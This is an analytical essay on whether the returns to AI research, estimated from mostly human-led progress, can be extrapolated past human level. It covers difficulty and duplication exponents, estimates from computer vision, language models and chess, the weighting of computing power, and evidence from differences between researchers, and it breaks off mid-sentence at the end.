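# Whether the difficulty of improving AI, measured below human level, predicts the difficulty above it

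## What the exponent measures and what extrapolating it assumes

AI companies now use AI systems for part of the research that produces the next AI systems. Whether this loop makes progress speed up, hold steady or slow down depends a good deal on how much harder each improvement is than the one before. Economists express this as an exponent, which they estimate by comparing the amount of research on a technology with how much the technology improved. All the estimates for AI are based on research done by humans, sometimes with AI doing part of the work. Forecasters apply these estimates to systems and researchers that exceed human ability.

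Doubt about that last step predates the estimates. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls raising it with the futurist Ray Kurzweil in a discussion of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Kurzweil's chart ran one unbroken trend through a $1,000 computer as powerful as a human brain, then through computers a thousand and a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky asked why the trend should keep its pace once computers far exceed the brains that design them. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep it going. He then suggested, on the spot, that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them, which would leave the doubling time unchanged. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

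Yudkowsky reads Moore's law as recording only how fast human engineers moved along an underlying difficulty curve for chips, so faster engineers should move along it faster. In his deliberately naive version, computing speed doubles in 18 months with human researchers. If the researchers then run on the computers, the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5, so speed reaches infinity after 36 months. He doesn't believe the figure, but he thinks the direction is right. Minds running a million times faster than ours would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and he argues that it would be odd to expect them to need the usual 18 months for their next chip.

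### The law of motion

Kurzweil's answer and Yudkowsky's naive extrapolation are both special cases of one equation. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI in this form:

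dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software quality, E is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality rises. Dividing both sides by A makes the equation easier to read, because the left side becomes a growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = A^(−β) · E^λ

The difficulty exponent, β, sets how quickly further improvement gets harder as the technology improves. If effort stays fixed and β is 1, each doubling of A halves its growth rate. If the first doubling takes one year, the second then takes two and the third takes four. If β is 0.5 instead, the second takes about 1.4 years and the third takes two.

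The duplication exponent, λ, sets how much the pace rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory that quadruples its staff only doubles its pace, because people repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this effect "stepping on toes" and the effect behind β "fishing out". Ord caps λ at 1, but Chan and colleagues use an average estimate of 1.40. That figure can't measure duplication alone, since it implies that doubling the staff more than doubles the pace.

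Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research: how many times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r is 1.2. One doubling of cumulative effort then multiplies A by about 2.3. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and the same doubling of effort multiplies A by only 1.7. This reading of r is exact when effort has been growing at a steady rate for some time, and Erdil and colleagues accordingly describe r as the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of the input. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 at the same point, but away from that point the two agree only when β is 1.)

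### When AI supplies the effort

Now let AI do all of the research on a fixed stock of computers, and let research effort rise in proportion to software quality, so that E = kA for some constant k. Three lines are enough:

1. dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (kA)^λ
2. dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)
3. (1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The last line shows that progress accelerates if λ is larger than β (that is, if r is above 1), because the growth rate then rises with A. If r is below 1, software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration from better software, with computing hardware and human labour held fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published central estimates of r that all lie between 0.8 and 4, a range that includes the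 threshold of 1.

Kurzweil's improvised answer corresponds to r = 1, where rising difficulty and rising ability cancel and the pace never changes. Yudkowsky's 36-month calculation corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which means a team of engineers of constant size produces doublings at a steady rate forever. Real chipmaking doesn't fit β = 0 because, as Yudkowsky notes, Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of processors.

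The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) writes the excess exponent as λ − β = β(r − 1), so it depends on β as well as r. If r is 1.4, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 1.32 when β is 1 but by only 1.07 when β is 0.25, so forecasters who agree about r can still expect quite different progress over a decade.

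The most doubtful step is E = kA. Chan and colleagues justify it in two ways, the second much weaker than the first. If A measures inference efficiency, meaning how little computation a system needs to run at a given level of performance, then doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers that the same machines can run, and the proportionality follows almost directly. If A measures training efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level, then increasing A makes the researchers more capable without increasing their number. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in line with ability, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

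This matters because the available estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns for this reason that the r = 1 line does not strictly apply to some of its results. Ord objects that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion of labour, and that an explosion of intelligence still needs to be modelled.

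### Two things the word "difficulty" blurs

People who say that AI research will get harder may have either of two quantities in mind: how much harder the next improvement is for a designer of given ability, or how much more an abler designer gets done. Kurzweil's answer conflated the two, as does anyone who concludes directly from "ideas are getting harder to find" that "self-improvement will fizzle". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses separate terms for the increasing difficulty of research at the frontier and for the productivity that abler researchers feed back into the self-improvement loop. The loop sustains itself only where that productivity makes up for the increasing difficulty.

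Adding one exponent to the law of motion makes the same separation. Write E = kA^γ, where γ is the percentage by which research effort rises when the designer's own quality rises by one per cent. The condition for acceleration becomes λγ > β, or equivalently rγ > 1. The standard model sets γ to 1, so γ doesn't appear in it. If r is 0.8, the standard model predicts that progress fades, but if γ is 1.5, then rγ is 1.2 and progress accelerates. The error can also run the other way. If r is 1.2, the standard model predicts acceleration, but with γ at 0.7, rγ is 0.84 and progress fades.

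Tadepalli gives a reason to doubt that γ is near 1. A model that counts research in units of effort implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and it is hard to disagree. Chan and colleagues make a similar remark about mediocre researchers and a genius, and conclude that gains in ability may be worth more than the proportional rule allows. Neither they nor Tadepalli measure how much more. Tadepalli proposes splitting research into separate tasks and letting quantity substitute for quality only within each task, which he considers a more palatable version of the same assumption.

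Software quality has no natural unit, so a value of β means little unless we know what A measures. If a forecaster replaces A with its square, for example, β and γ both halve, while λγ/β stays the same. Taking a logarithm causes a bigger problem, because a power law in a quantity is not a power law in its logarithm. Ord points out that the Elo rating, the usual scale of playing strength in chess, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. An exponent that is constant on one of these scales will drift on the other, so any claim that the exponent stays constant has to specify the scale.

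### Human level, for systems and for designers

"Human level" has several meanings in this literature. On Kurzweil's chart, a computer reached human level when its raw computing power matched a brain's. Yudkowsky strongly rejected that as a way to predict when AI arrives. Tadepalli works with the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Chan and colleagues speak of expert-level ability at AI research. The most useful standard for judging an extrapolation is the performance of the best human experts at the task, because beyond that level there are no humans to compare AI with.

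The standard applies separately to the system (the AI being improved) and the designer (whoever improves it). A chess engine can be far above human level at chess even though ordinary programmers wrote all its code. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | System below human level | System above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Human designers | Most of past machine learning; early chess engines; present AI laboratories, on tasks where experts still beat their systems. Long records, and the source of most estimates. | Modern chess engines; present AI laboratories, on the tasks where their systems beat experts. Good records in very few fields. |
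| Designers beyond human level | Isolated steps only, such as AI that picks promising research ideas better than experts do. | Almost no data. |

The top row has many entries because, as Yudkowsky observes, essentially constant human brains carried out all the technological progress in known history. The historical record therefore shows how difficulty rises for human minds with better tools, larger teams and accumulated knowledge. It contains no case in which the minds themselves improved by a large factor.

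Today's AI laboratories also belong in the top row, though near its lower edge. Their designer is a team of people and AI systems. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, and that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. They also report that AI systems have beaten human experts at one AI safety research problem, and that others in some situations predict better than experts which ideas will work. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Such a team gets more done than its human members would alone, which is a weaker condition than having a designer that surpasses the best people across the whole job.

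Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend most on the bottom right cell, where superhuman designers improve superhuman systems. The neighbouring cells provide only partial evidence about it. Chess engines can show whether β changes once a system passes human level, but people designed them, so they aren't evidence about γ. The automation of AI research may provide some evidence about γ, but so far only for designers up to about human level. Combining this evidence assumes that the effects of the system's level and the designers' level don't interact, but they might. If improvement slows in a superhuman system that people designed, the cause could be the difficulty of the problem or the limits of its designers.

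When a system improves at AI research itself, the system and the designer are the same, so both cross human level together. The system therefore moves diagonally across the table, from the top left towards the bottom right, without stopping in the cell for which chess provides evidence.

### What has to stay constant

Extrapolating today's exponents past human level assumes that β, λ and γ all keep their values. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that the growth rate of software quality rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which would take roughly a year and a half. Those doublings amount to a 360-fold improvement in software, and the calculation assumes that the difficulty exponent stays at the value human researchers experienced throughout.

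β cannot stay constant forever. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. But a forecaster only needs β to hold over the next few hundredfold of improvement, and a distant limit is no evidence against that. The power law is itself only a convenient choice, as Ord shows by working through other growth curves.

Extrapolating λ is a problem because AI could make the research workforce far larger. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one developer's present computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, roughly a thousandfold increase in effort. If λ stays at 0.5, that increase raises the pace of progress about 32-fold. If λ drops to 0.25 after the first tenfold increase in effort, the pace rises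 only tenfold. Chan and colleagues concede that economists have validated such models against growth of a few per cent a year, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers are available.

Extrapolating γ assumes that each increment of designer ability brings the same proportional gain as the last, including increments beyond what any human has had. Tadepalli states that his model holds its elasticities constant at every level of technology. He also says this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. The model counts an AI that surpasses the best people at choosing research directions only as a more efficient worker on that one task.

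A forecast of whether progress accelerates requires only that λγ/β stay on the same side of 1. Difficulty could rise without changing the outcome if the gains from ability rose too. Kurzweil's second answer was a claim of this kind, but it also required the two to cancel exactly, which is a much stronger condition.

### Regime changes and one-off jumps

An exponent can seem to have changed when it hasn't. A regime change is a lasting change in the exponent, which makes every later improvement harder or easier than the old trend implies. A one-off jump is a sudden gain after which the old exponent resumes. If the exponents are constant and research effort grows steadily, a graph of the logarithm of A against the logarithm of cumulative research effort is a straight line with slope r. A one-off jump raises this line without changing its slope, whereas a regime change gives it a new slope.

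The open-source chess engine Stockfish may be an example of a jump. Erdil and colleagues find that its efficiency rose sharply in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. A jump like that can distort an estimate of r. Suppose the true value of r is 0.8 and cumulative effort doubles five times, which should double A four times. If a single jump adds two more doublings of A, anyone who compares only the first and last points will count six doublings of A for five of effort and report an r of 1.2. A process that fades will then look like one that explodes. Erdil and colleagues call dividing one overall growth rate by another "naive", and they discuss statistical models that explicitly allow for jumps.

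A one-off gain in A and a lasting rise in β affect a forecast very differently. With the figures from Chan and colleagues and AI supplying all the effort, a fourfold gain in A immediately raises the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.7, and the old acceleration then continues from that higher level. If β instead rises from 1.01 to 1.5 after four doublings and stays there, the pace has nearly tripled by then but begins to fall, with each later doubling taking about 7% longer than the one before.

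Yudkowsky allows that the difficulty curve might steepen like this at some arbitrary point. But he rejects the idea that chips would suddenly become much harder to build just as AIs start doing the research, calling it a "miraculous irregularity" unless someone can give a reason for the timing. If the curve steepens later, the gains before that point are still available, which in this example means the near-tripling.

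## Estimating the exponent from past AI research

To estimate r, researchers choose a measure of software quality (A) and a measure of research effort (E), collect a history of each, and look for exponents that make the law of motion reproduce that history. The hard part is choosing the measures, and defensible choices give values of r both above and below 1.

### One estimate by hand

The simplest method assumes that software and effort have both grown at steady rates for some time. If the growth rate of A is constant, then A^(−β) · E^λ must be constant too, which happens only if rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty:

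β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of E)

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimate that the training efficiency of language models grew at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, which means that it tripled annually. They estimate that OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year, or about 2.3-fold annually, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Dividing 1.1 by 0.85 gives an r of 1.3, so each doubling of staff went with 1.3 doublings of efficiency. That is above the threshold of 1, but the calculation leaves out OpenAI's computers, which also multiplied over those years.

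Erdil and colleagues show that dividing growth rates works well only when effort rises steadily and λ is fairly large. If λ is small, extra effort barely changes the pace of progress, and the ratio includes progress that would have happened without the growth in effort. In computer chess, where they could compare it with a full statistical fit, the ratio was almost three times too high.

### Fitting the law of motion to a single growth rate

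Fitting the full law requires more data than most areas of AI have. The law has three unknowns (β, λ and a constant that sets the overall speed), so a researcher needs the value of A on at least four dates, and more if the model includes random fluctuation. Papers on AI efficiency usually report a single average, such as "efficiency doubled every nine months for a decade".

Erdil and colleagues get around this with Bayesian inference. They start with deliberately vague beliefs about β and λ, each with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7, which imply a 90% range for r from 0.027 to 37.5. They then update on the one observed growth rate, measuring effort by the number of distinct authors in each field recorded in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. They do this for two fields of machine learning and two older kinds of software: SAT solvers, which search for true-or-false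 values that satisfy a logical formula, and linear programming solvers, which find the best solution to a problem with linear constraints.

| Field | Measure of output and period | Doubling time | Ratio of growth rates | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Training efficiency, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Sample efficiency (how little experience a system needs to learn a task), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
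| SAT solvers | Solver efficiency, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Solver efficiency, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

For the two machine-learning fields, the Bayesian method's central estimates are close to what simple division gives, and the method mainly adds the interval around them. The estimates are close partly because Erdil and colleagues set the time scale of their initial beliefs so that steady growth of both software and effort is the typical outcome. They warn that this setting matters a good deal.

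Three of the four intervals include 1, but in all three, r is more likely to be above 1 than below it. The probability that r is above 1 is more than three quarters for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but only a little over half for linear programming. The SAT interval lies entirely above 1, but Erdil and colleagues didn't really measure the doubling time behind it. They derived it by combining a published statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress on these problems with the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

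All these intervals also assume that the law of motion is right, which nobody can check against one data point. Epoch AI therefore gives more weight to its chess estimate of about 0.8, which is based on far more detailed data.

### Later estimates for AI

Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, whose 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 just clears the threshold. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include it. (Ho and Whitfill describe their measure of effort as a count of papers, while Chan and colleagues describe it as a count of authors.)

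In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson instead gathered existing estimates, gave computer vision the most weight among the direct estimates of r, and then adjusted for what training efficiency leaves out. They think improvements made after the main training run might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might plausibly raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess for r is about 1 to 4, which drops to about 0.5 to 2 once they allow for a fixed stock of hardware. The adjustments are judgements, so these ranges don't have the statistical meaning of the Bayesian intervals.

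One estimate of r depends heavily on which algorithms were sampled. Across many families of algorithms, in AI and outside it, the median rate of improvement on large problems was 28% a year. Dividing this by the growth in American programming jobs and computer-science degrees, roughly 7% a year, gives an r of about 4. But nearly half of the families hardly improved at all, so the median family was only just outside the stagnant group. With a few more stagnant families in the sample, the same method would have given an r near zero. Forethought advises taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

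### Which improvements count

For language models, even the pace of training efficiency is uncertain by a factor of two or three. Forethought cites an estimate that training efficiency doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. Combined with the growth of OpenAI's staff, a 5-month doubling would give an r of 2.0 and a 14-month doubling an r of 0.7. More recent figures also differ. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, became 700 times cheaper between 2019 and 2026, a doubling every 9 months.

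Part of the disagreement is about method. One approach tracks how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. The other fits a statistical model to the performance of many systems and estimates an average rate of software progress. Erdil and colleagues consider neither fully satisfactory. In image recognition, OpenAI used the first approach and found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, whereas the second gave the 9 months in the table. Replacing 9 with 16 would lower the estimate of r from about 1.4 to about 0.8. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods, but the first approach does leave out gains that appear only at large scale.

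Most of the AI estimates use training efficiency, although inference efficiency fits the r = 1 threshold better. The two may well improve at similar rates, as they did in image recognition. OpenAI found that the computation needed to run a system of given accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, halving every 15 months, while the computation needed to train one halved every 16 months.

The evidence from language models is less clear. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the amount of text a user could buy per dollar, at equal performance, doubled every 3.6 months from November 2021. Some of that came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so Forethought estimates a doubling time of 6 months for both kinds of efficiency. How fast prices fell also depends heavily on the milestone chosen, and Chan and colleagues cite annual falls ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold. They conclude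 that nobody yet knows how similar r is under the two measures.

Most of these figures also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as further training on particular skills, better instructions, and software that lets it use tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved performance on particular tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. Leaving these improvements out clearly makes r too low if the count of researchers includes the people who produced them, as a count of OpenAI's staff would.

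The size of the underestimate depends on how often such gains recur. A fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings. If one such gain applied generally and arrived once in three years, it would raise the OpenAI estimate from 1.3 to about 1.9. r would double permanently only if these innovations kept arriving as fast as improvements in the original training. A burst of them after 2022, when companies first worked hard on this, would be a one-time jump that made r look high for a few years.

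### Whose work counts as effort

Leaving researchers out of a count biases the estimate of r only if their number has grown at a different rate from the number of researchers counted. For example, language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a neural network and came largely from computer vision. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who did that work, and counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out the academics whose research OpenAI draws on.

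Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic effort has grown more slowly than effort inside the companies. If so, including it would raise r. For example, if half of the relevant effort grew like OpenAI's staff, at 0.85 a year, and the other half grew at 0.4, average growth would be about 0.63, and r would rise from 1.3 to about 1.8. But Ho and Whitfill also say that ideas from outside the companies may be much less useful, because many may not work at the scale of the largest models.

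New fields make this problem worse. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow counts grow faster than broad ones because they start from a low base. Their count for computer vision covers papers tagged with both computer vision and deep learning. Their growth ratio implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months, a nearly 600-fold increase over the decade. Some of those authors were presumably vision researchers who had changed their methods. A count of everyone working on computer vision would have grown more slowly and produced a higher r.

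Headcounts also don't measure researchers' ability. If a booming field takes in less able people, effective effort grows more slowly than the headcount, and the true r is higher than the estimate. If pay rises and draws in more able people, the true r is lower than the estimate.

A more basic worry is whether the counted effort drives the measured progress at all. Erdil and colleagues think a measure of effort should at least let a researcher reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, meaning that effort has no effect. Even annual productivity data for the whole American economy from 1948 to 2014 don't meet this standard (p = 0.13). Researchers can't run the test on the machine-learning fields, which have only one data point each. The estimates of r for these fields assume that more authors caused faster progress, but causation could also run the other way, since people move into fields that are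 already advancing quickly. The assumption is reasonable, because it would be surprising if AI researchers had no effect on AI, but the strength of that effect is what the estimate is meant to measure.

### Computing power as an input

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, so a laboratory with more computers can test more ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, or about 3.7-fold. To combine it with staff, they weight each growth rate by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which gives computing a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, including pay in shares and taking in a broader set of research costs raises the figure to about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill settle on 67%. Their figures then give:

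growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

Counting computers as part of the research effort has lowered the estimate of r from 1.3 to just below 1, with no change in the measure of software progress.

Computing power matters a second time when forecasters apply the estimate to a software intelligence explosion, in which labour multiplies but the stock of computers doesn't. Let L be labour, K computing power and ε the weight on computing power, and combine the two in the form that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

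1. E = L^(1−ε) · K^ε
2. With K fixed and L rising in proportion to A, E rises in proportion to A^(1−ε).
3. Progress accelerates only if (1−ε) · r is above 1.

With ε at about two thirds, Ho and Whitfill divide every estimate of r by three. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, and the OpenAI estimate becomes 0.32, all below 1. Even the top of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

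The correction could be too large or too small. For language models, with r at 1.9, progress would still accelerate if ε were below 0.47, and OpenAI's budget suggests a value well above that. But a share of spending measures the contribution of computing power only if the company buys its inputs in competitive markets, and it isn't clear that AI companies do. The Cobb-Douglas form also assumes a fixed degree to which labour can substitute for computers. If research needs more of both to keep growing, a fixed stock of computers stops the acceleration whatever the value of r.

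Ho and Whitfill treat a count of papers or authors as a proxy for labour and computing power together. If the count tracks only labour, the correction is too small. At OpenAI, computing power grew faster than staff, so on these weights labour accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in effort. If the same holds across a whole field, an estimate based on authors should be divided by a number closer to four than three.

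Forethought makes a smaller correction for fixed hardware, cutting its range roughly in half. It argues that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments to large systems. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

Forethought's range extends above 1, while Ho and Whitfill's corrected estimates do not, more because of Forethought's upward adjustments than because of the size of this correction. Applying both of Forethought's possible doublings, one for gains after the main training run and one for new capabilities, to the central estimate for language models, 1.9, gives an r of 2.5 even after division by three. Without the doublings, r is 0.63. Whether the forecast puts r above 1 therefore depends on two multipliers that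 nobody has measured. The multiplier for capabilities is close to a guess at γ, the extra research effort that a more capable designer supplies, and has little to do with how difficulty rises.

Better data would help with some of this. Cunningham and colleagues list how research spending is divided between people, data and computing as one of the biggest unknowns that AI companies could clear up. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would measure the effect of computing power directly, which is hard to do from the historical record because software, staff and computers all grew together. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates from such a period may attribute to software gains that depended on growing computing power, which would make r too high.

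### Why the data say little about β itself

The estimates so far are of the ratio λ/β, and the difficulty exponent, β, is much less certain than the ratio. If research effort and software have both doubled every year, the data fit equally well whether extra researchers help a lot and difficulty rises steeply, or extra researchers help little and difficulty rises gently. To tell which is true, a researcher needs a period in which effort changed sharply while software quality did not, such as during a sudden hiring freeze.

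Erdil and colleagues calculate how much information is lost because of the overlap. In the American productivity data, effort and output have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of observations are about as useful for separating λ from β as three years would be without the overlap. When the data have only a single growth rate, as in machine learning, they contain no separate information about the two exponents, and the estimates depend mostly on the initial beliefs.

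For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues report a β of 0.99 with a 90% interval from 0.22 to 4.05, and a λ of 1.41 with an interval from 0.29 to 6.02. With effort held fixed, the low end for β would make each doubling of efficiency take 17% longer than the last, while the high end would make it take nearly 17 times as long. Both exponents had a prior median of 1. The data implied an r of about 1.4, which the fit matched by raising λ and leaving β almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning shows the same pattern, with β at 1.02 and λ at 1.48.

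Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, an average over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which exceeds the usual cap of 1. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to the lack of data, but they hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

That hope may be justified, but the timing of a forecast still depends on the separate exponents. Chan and colleagues' exponents give a tenfold speed-up in about 17 months. If r stays the same but λ is 1, then β is 0.72 and the same calculation gives about 23 months. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.43 and the result is about three years. The historical record is no basis for choosing among these.

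### The range that the data cover

With a doubling time of 9 months, training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 13 times in ten years, a 10,000-fold improvement. Chan and colleagues need only about 8.5 more doublings for their tenfold speed-up. If the estimates showed a steady exponent across those 13 doublings, extending it over another 8 or 9 would be a fairly modest step.

These estimates can't show whether the exponent stayed constant, because each is an average over the whole period. An r of 1.45 for computer vision is consistent with a constant exponent, but also with an r of 1.8 over the first half of the growth in effort and 1.1 over the second, in which case r would be heading below the threshold. The other records cover fewer years, four for reinforcement learning and about three for OpenAI's staff and computers.

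People did nearly all of the research in these records. AI systems began to write much of the code at AI companies only after most of the data had been collected. The computing power available to researchers also multiplied throughout, so none of the records covers a period when software had to improve while hardware stayed fixed, as it would in a software intelligence explosion.

The systems were also mostly well below expert level, especially at research. According to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems of 2023 could complete only research tasks that take a person seconds, and the 8-month doubling time for language models covers the years up to then. Even where an image classifier or a game-playing system overtook people during these years, we can't tell from a single average rate whether its next improvements became harder to find.

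## Estimating returns from differences between people and between species

Past AI research shows little about what a much abler designer would add, because people of roughly constant ability did nearly all of it. Some forecasters therefore look at differences between people. If the best researchers get several times as much done as typical ones despite having much the same kind of brain, then a system abler than any person should get more done still. Comparing colleagues at one moment holds the technology fixed, so it can inform γ, the exponent that turns a designer's quality into research effort, but not β, the difficulty exponent. Human evolution comes closer to measuring β, because natural selection kept improving one kind of system for millions of years while its own methods hardly changed.

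### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known version of this inference in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Yudkowsky quotes a later restatement of its "proportionality thesis", that within some class of systems, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, which builds one 10% more intelligent again, and so on. After 25 steps, the newest system is nearly 11 times as intelligent as the people who started. If each step instead brought half the percentage gain of the one before, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

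Chalmers thought that assuming proportional gains was, if anything, cautious. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. A 10% gain in intelligence might therefore lead to a gain of much more than 10% at the next step.

The example is a poor measurement because there is no fixed scale on which the gap in ability counts as small. The gap in output also shrinks if we compare Turing with his rivals. Alonzo Church published an equivalent answer to the same logic problem in 1936, and Konrad Zuse finished a programmable computer in 1941, independently of Turing. Without Turing, computers would probably have arrived somewhat later, and that delay better measures what his ability added.

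The thesis depends on β as well as γ. Turing and the average person faced the same unsolved problems, so comparing them can't show whether the problems get harder. Yudkowsky describes a sceptical scenario in which engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it does much less interesting work than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Self-improvement would fade in that scenario even if γ were as high as Chalmers supposed.

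### How unequal scientific output is

Publication records at least provide a distribution rather than a single example. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley compared how much staff at several American research laboratories had published. The rates roughly followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. A few people published many times as much as their typical colleagues.

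Shockley's explanation was that writing a paper requires several abilities whose effects multiply, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up. Someone 50% better than a colleague at each of eight such abilities would publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8 ≈ 25.6). This is a reason to expect output to rise exponentially with ability, at least within the human range.

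The same explanation implies that the rise might slow, because some of these abilities are success rates, which can't exceed 100%. Suppose four of the eight are success rates and the best researchers already manage 80% on each. Raising all four to 100% would multiply their output by only about 2.4, and any larger gain would have to come from the other four.

Later studies found similar inequality in many fields. Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis (2012) studied the performance of about 630,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a power law fitted better than a bell curve in 94% of their samples. Critics replied that counting rare achievements, such as papers in leading journals, tends to produce a lopsided distribution however ability is distributed. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) separated luck from ability by modelling each paper's citations as a random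 factor multiplied by a factor specific to the scientist. The scientist's factor varied widely between people but stayed stable through a career. A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers.

So researchers do differ in a lasting way, and the difference is probably multiplicative. But papers and citations only loosely measure how much faster a technology improves.

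### From a survey of colleagues to a rate of gain

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to measure something closer to research effort by focusing on research taste. It reasons that once AI writes all the code, a laboratory will be short of computers for experiments, and more code will hardly help. A researcher with better taste in experiments gets more progress out of the same computers.

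Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which choosing experiments accounted for 3.25. Before seeing the answers, the forecasters had guessed 4 times for the whole difference.

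Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated r from this spread. They assumed that building an AI as good as the median company researcher would take about 10 years of research in total at the 2025 pace, and that people would need another 5 years to make it as good as the best researcher. Over those 5 years, cumulative effort rises 1.5-fold, or about 0.6 doublings, while the AI's effect on the pace of research rises about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4. If the step took 10 years instead, r would be 2.3, so the estimate depends as much on the guessed length of this step as on the survey.

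They then extended the same line above the best human. Their next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. On that line, twice the gap takes twice as many doublings of effort, so cumulative effort has to grow 1.5-fold two more times, from 15 years' worth to about 34. People working without AI help would need another 19 years, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380. The forecast treats the gain in research speed the same way. Each gap multiplies the gain by 3.25, so two more gaps multiply it by about 10, from 25-fold to 250-fold.

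The group rebuilt the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) links taste to effective compute, which is the amount of computing that would train an equally good system with present-day methods. It rises when a company buys more computers or finds better software. A formula in the post and a reader's summary in the comments below it give the main steps and values:

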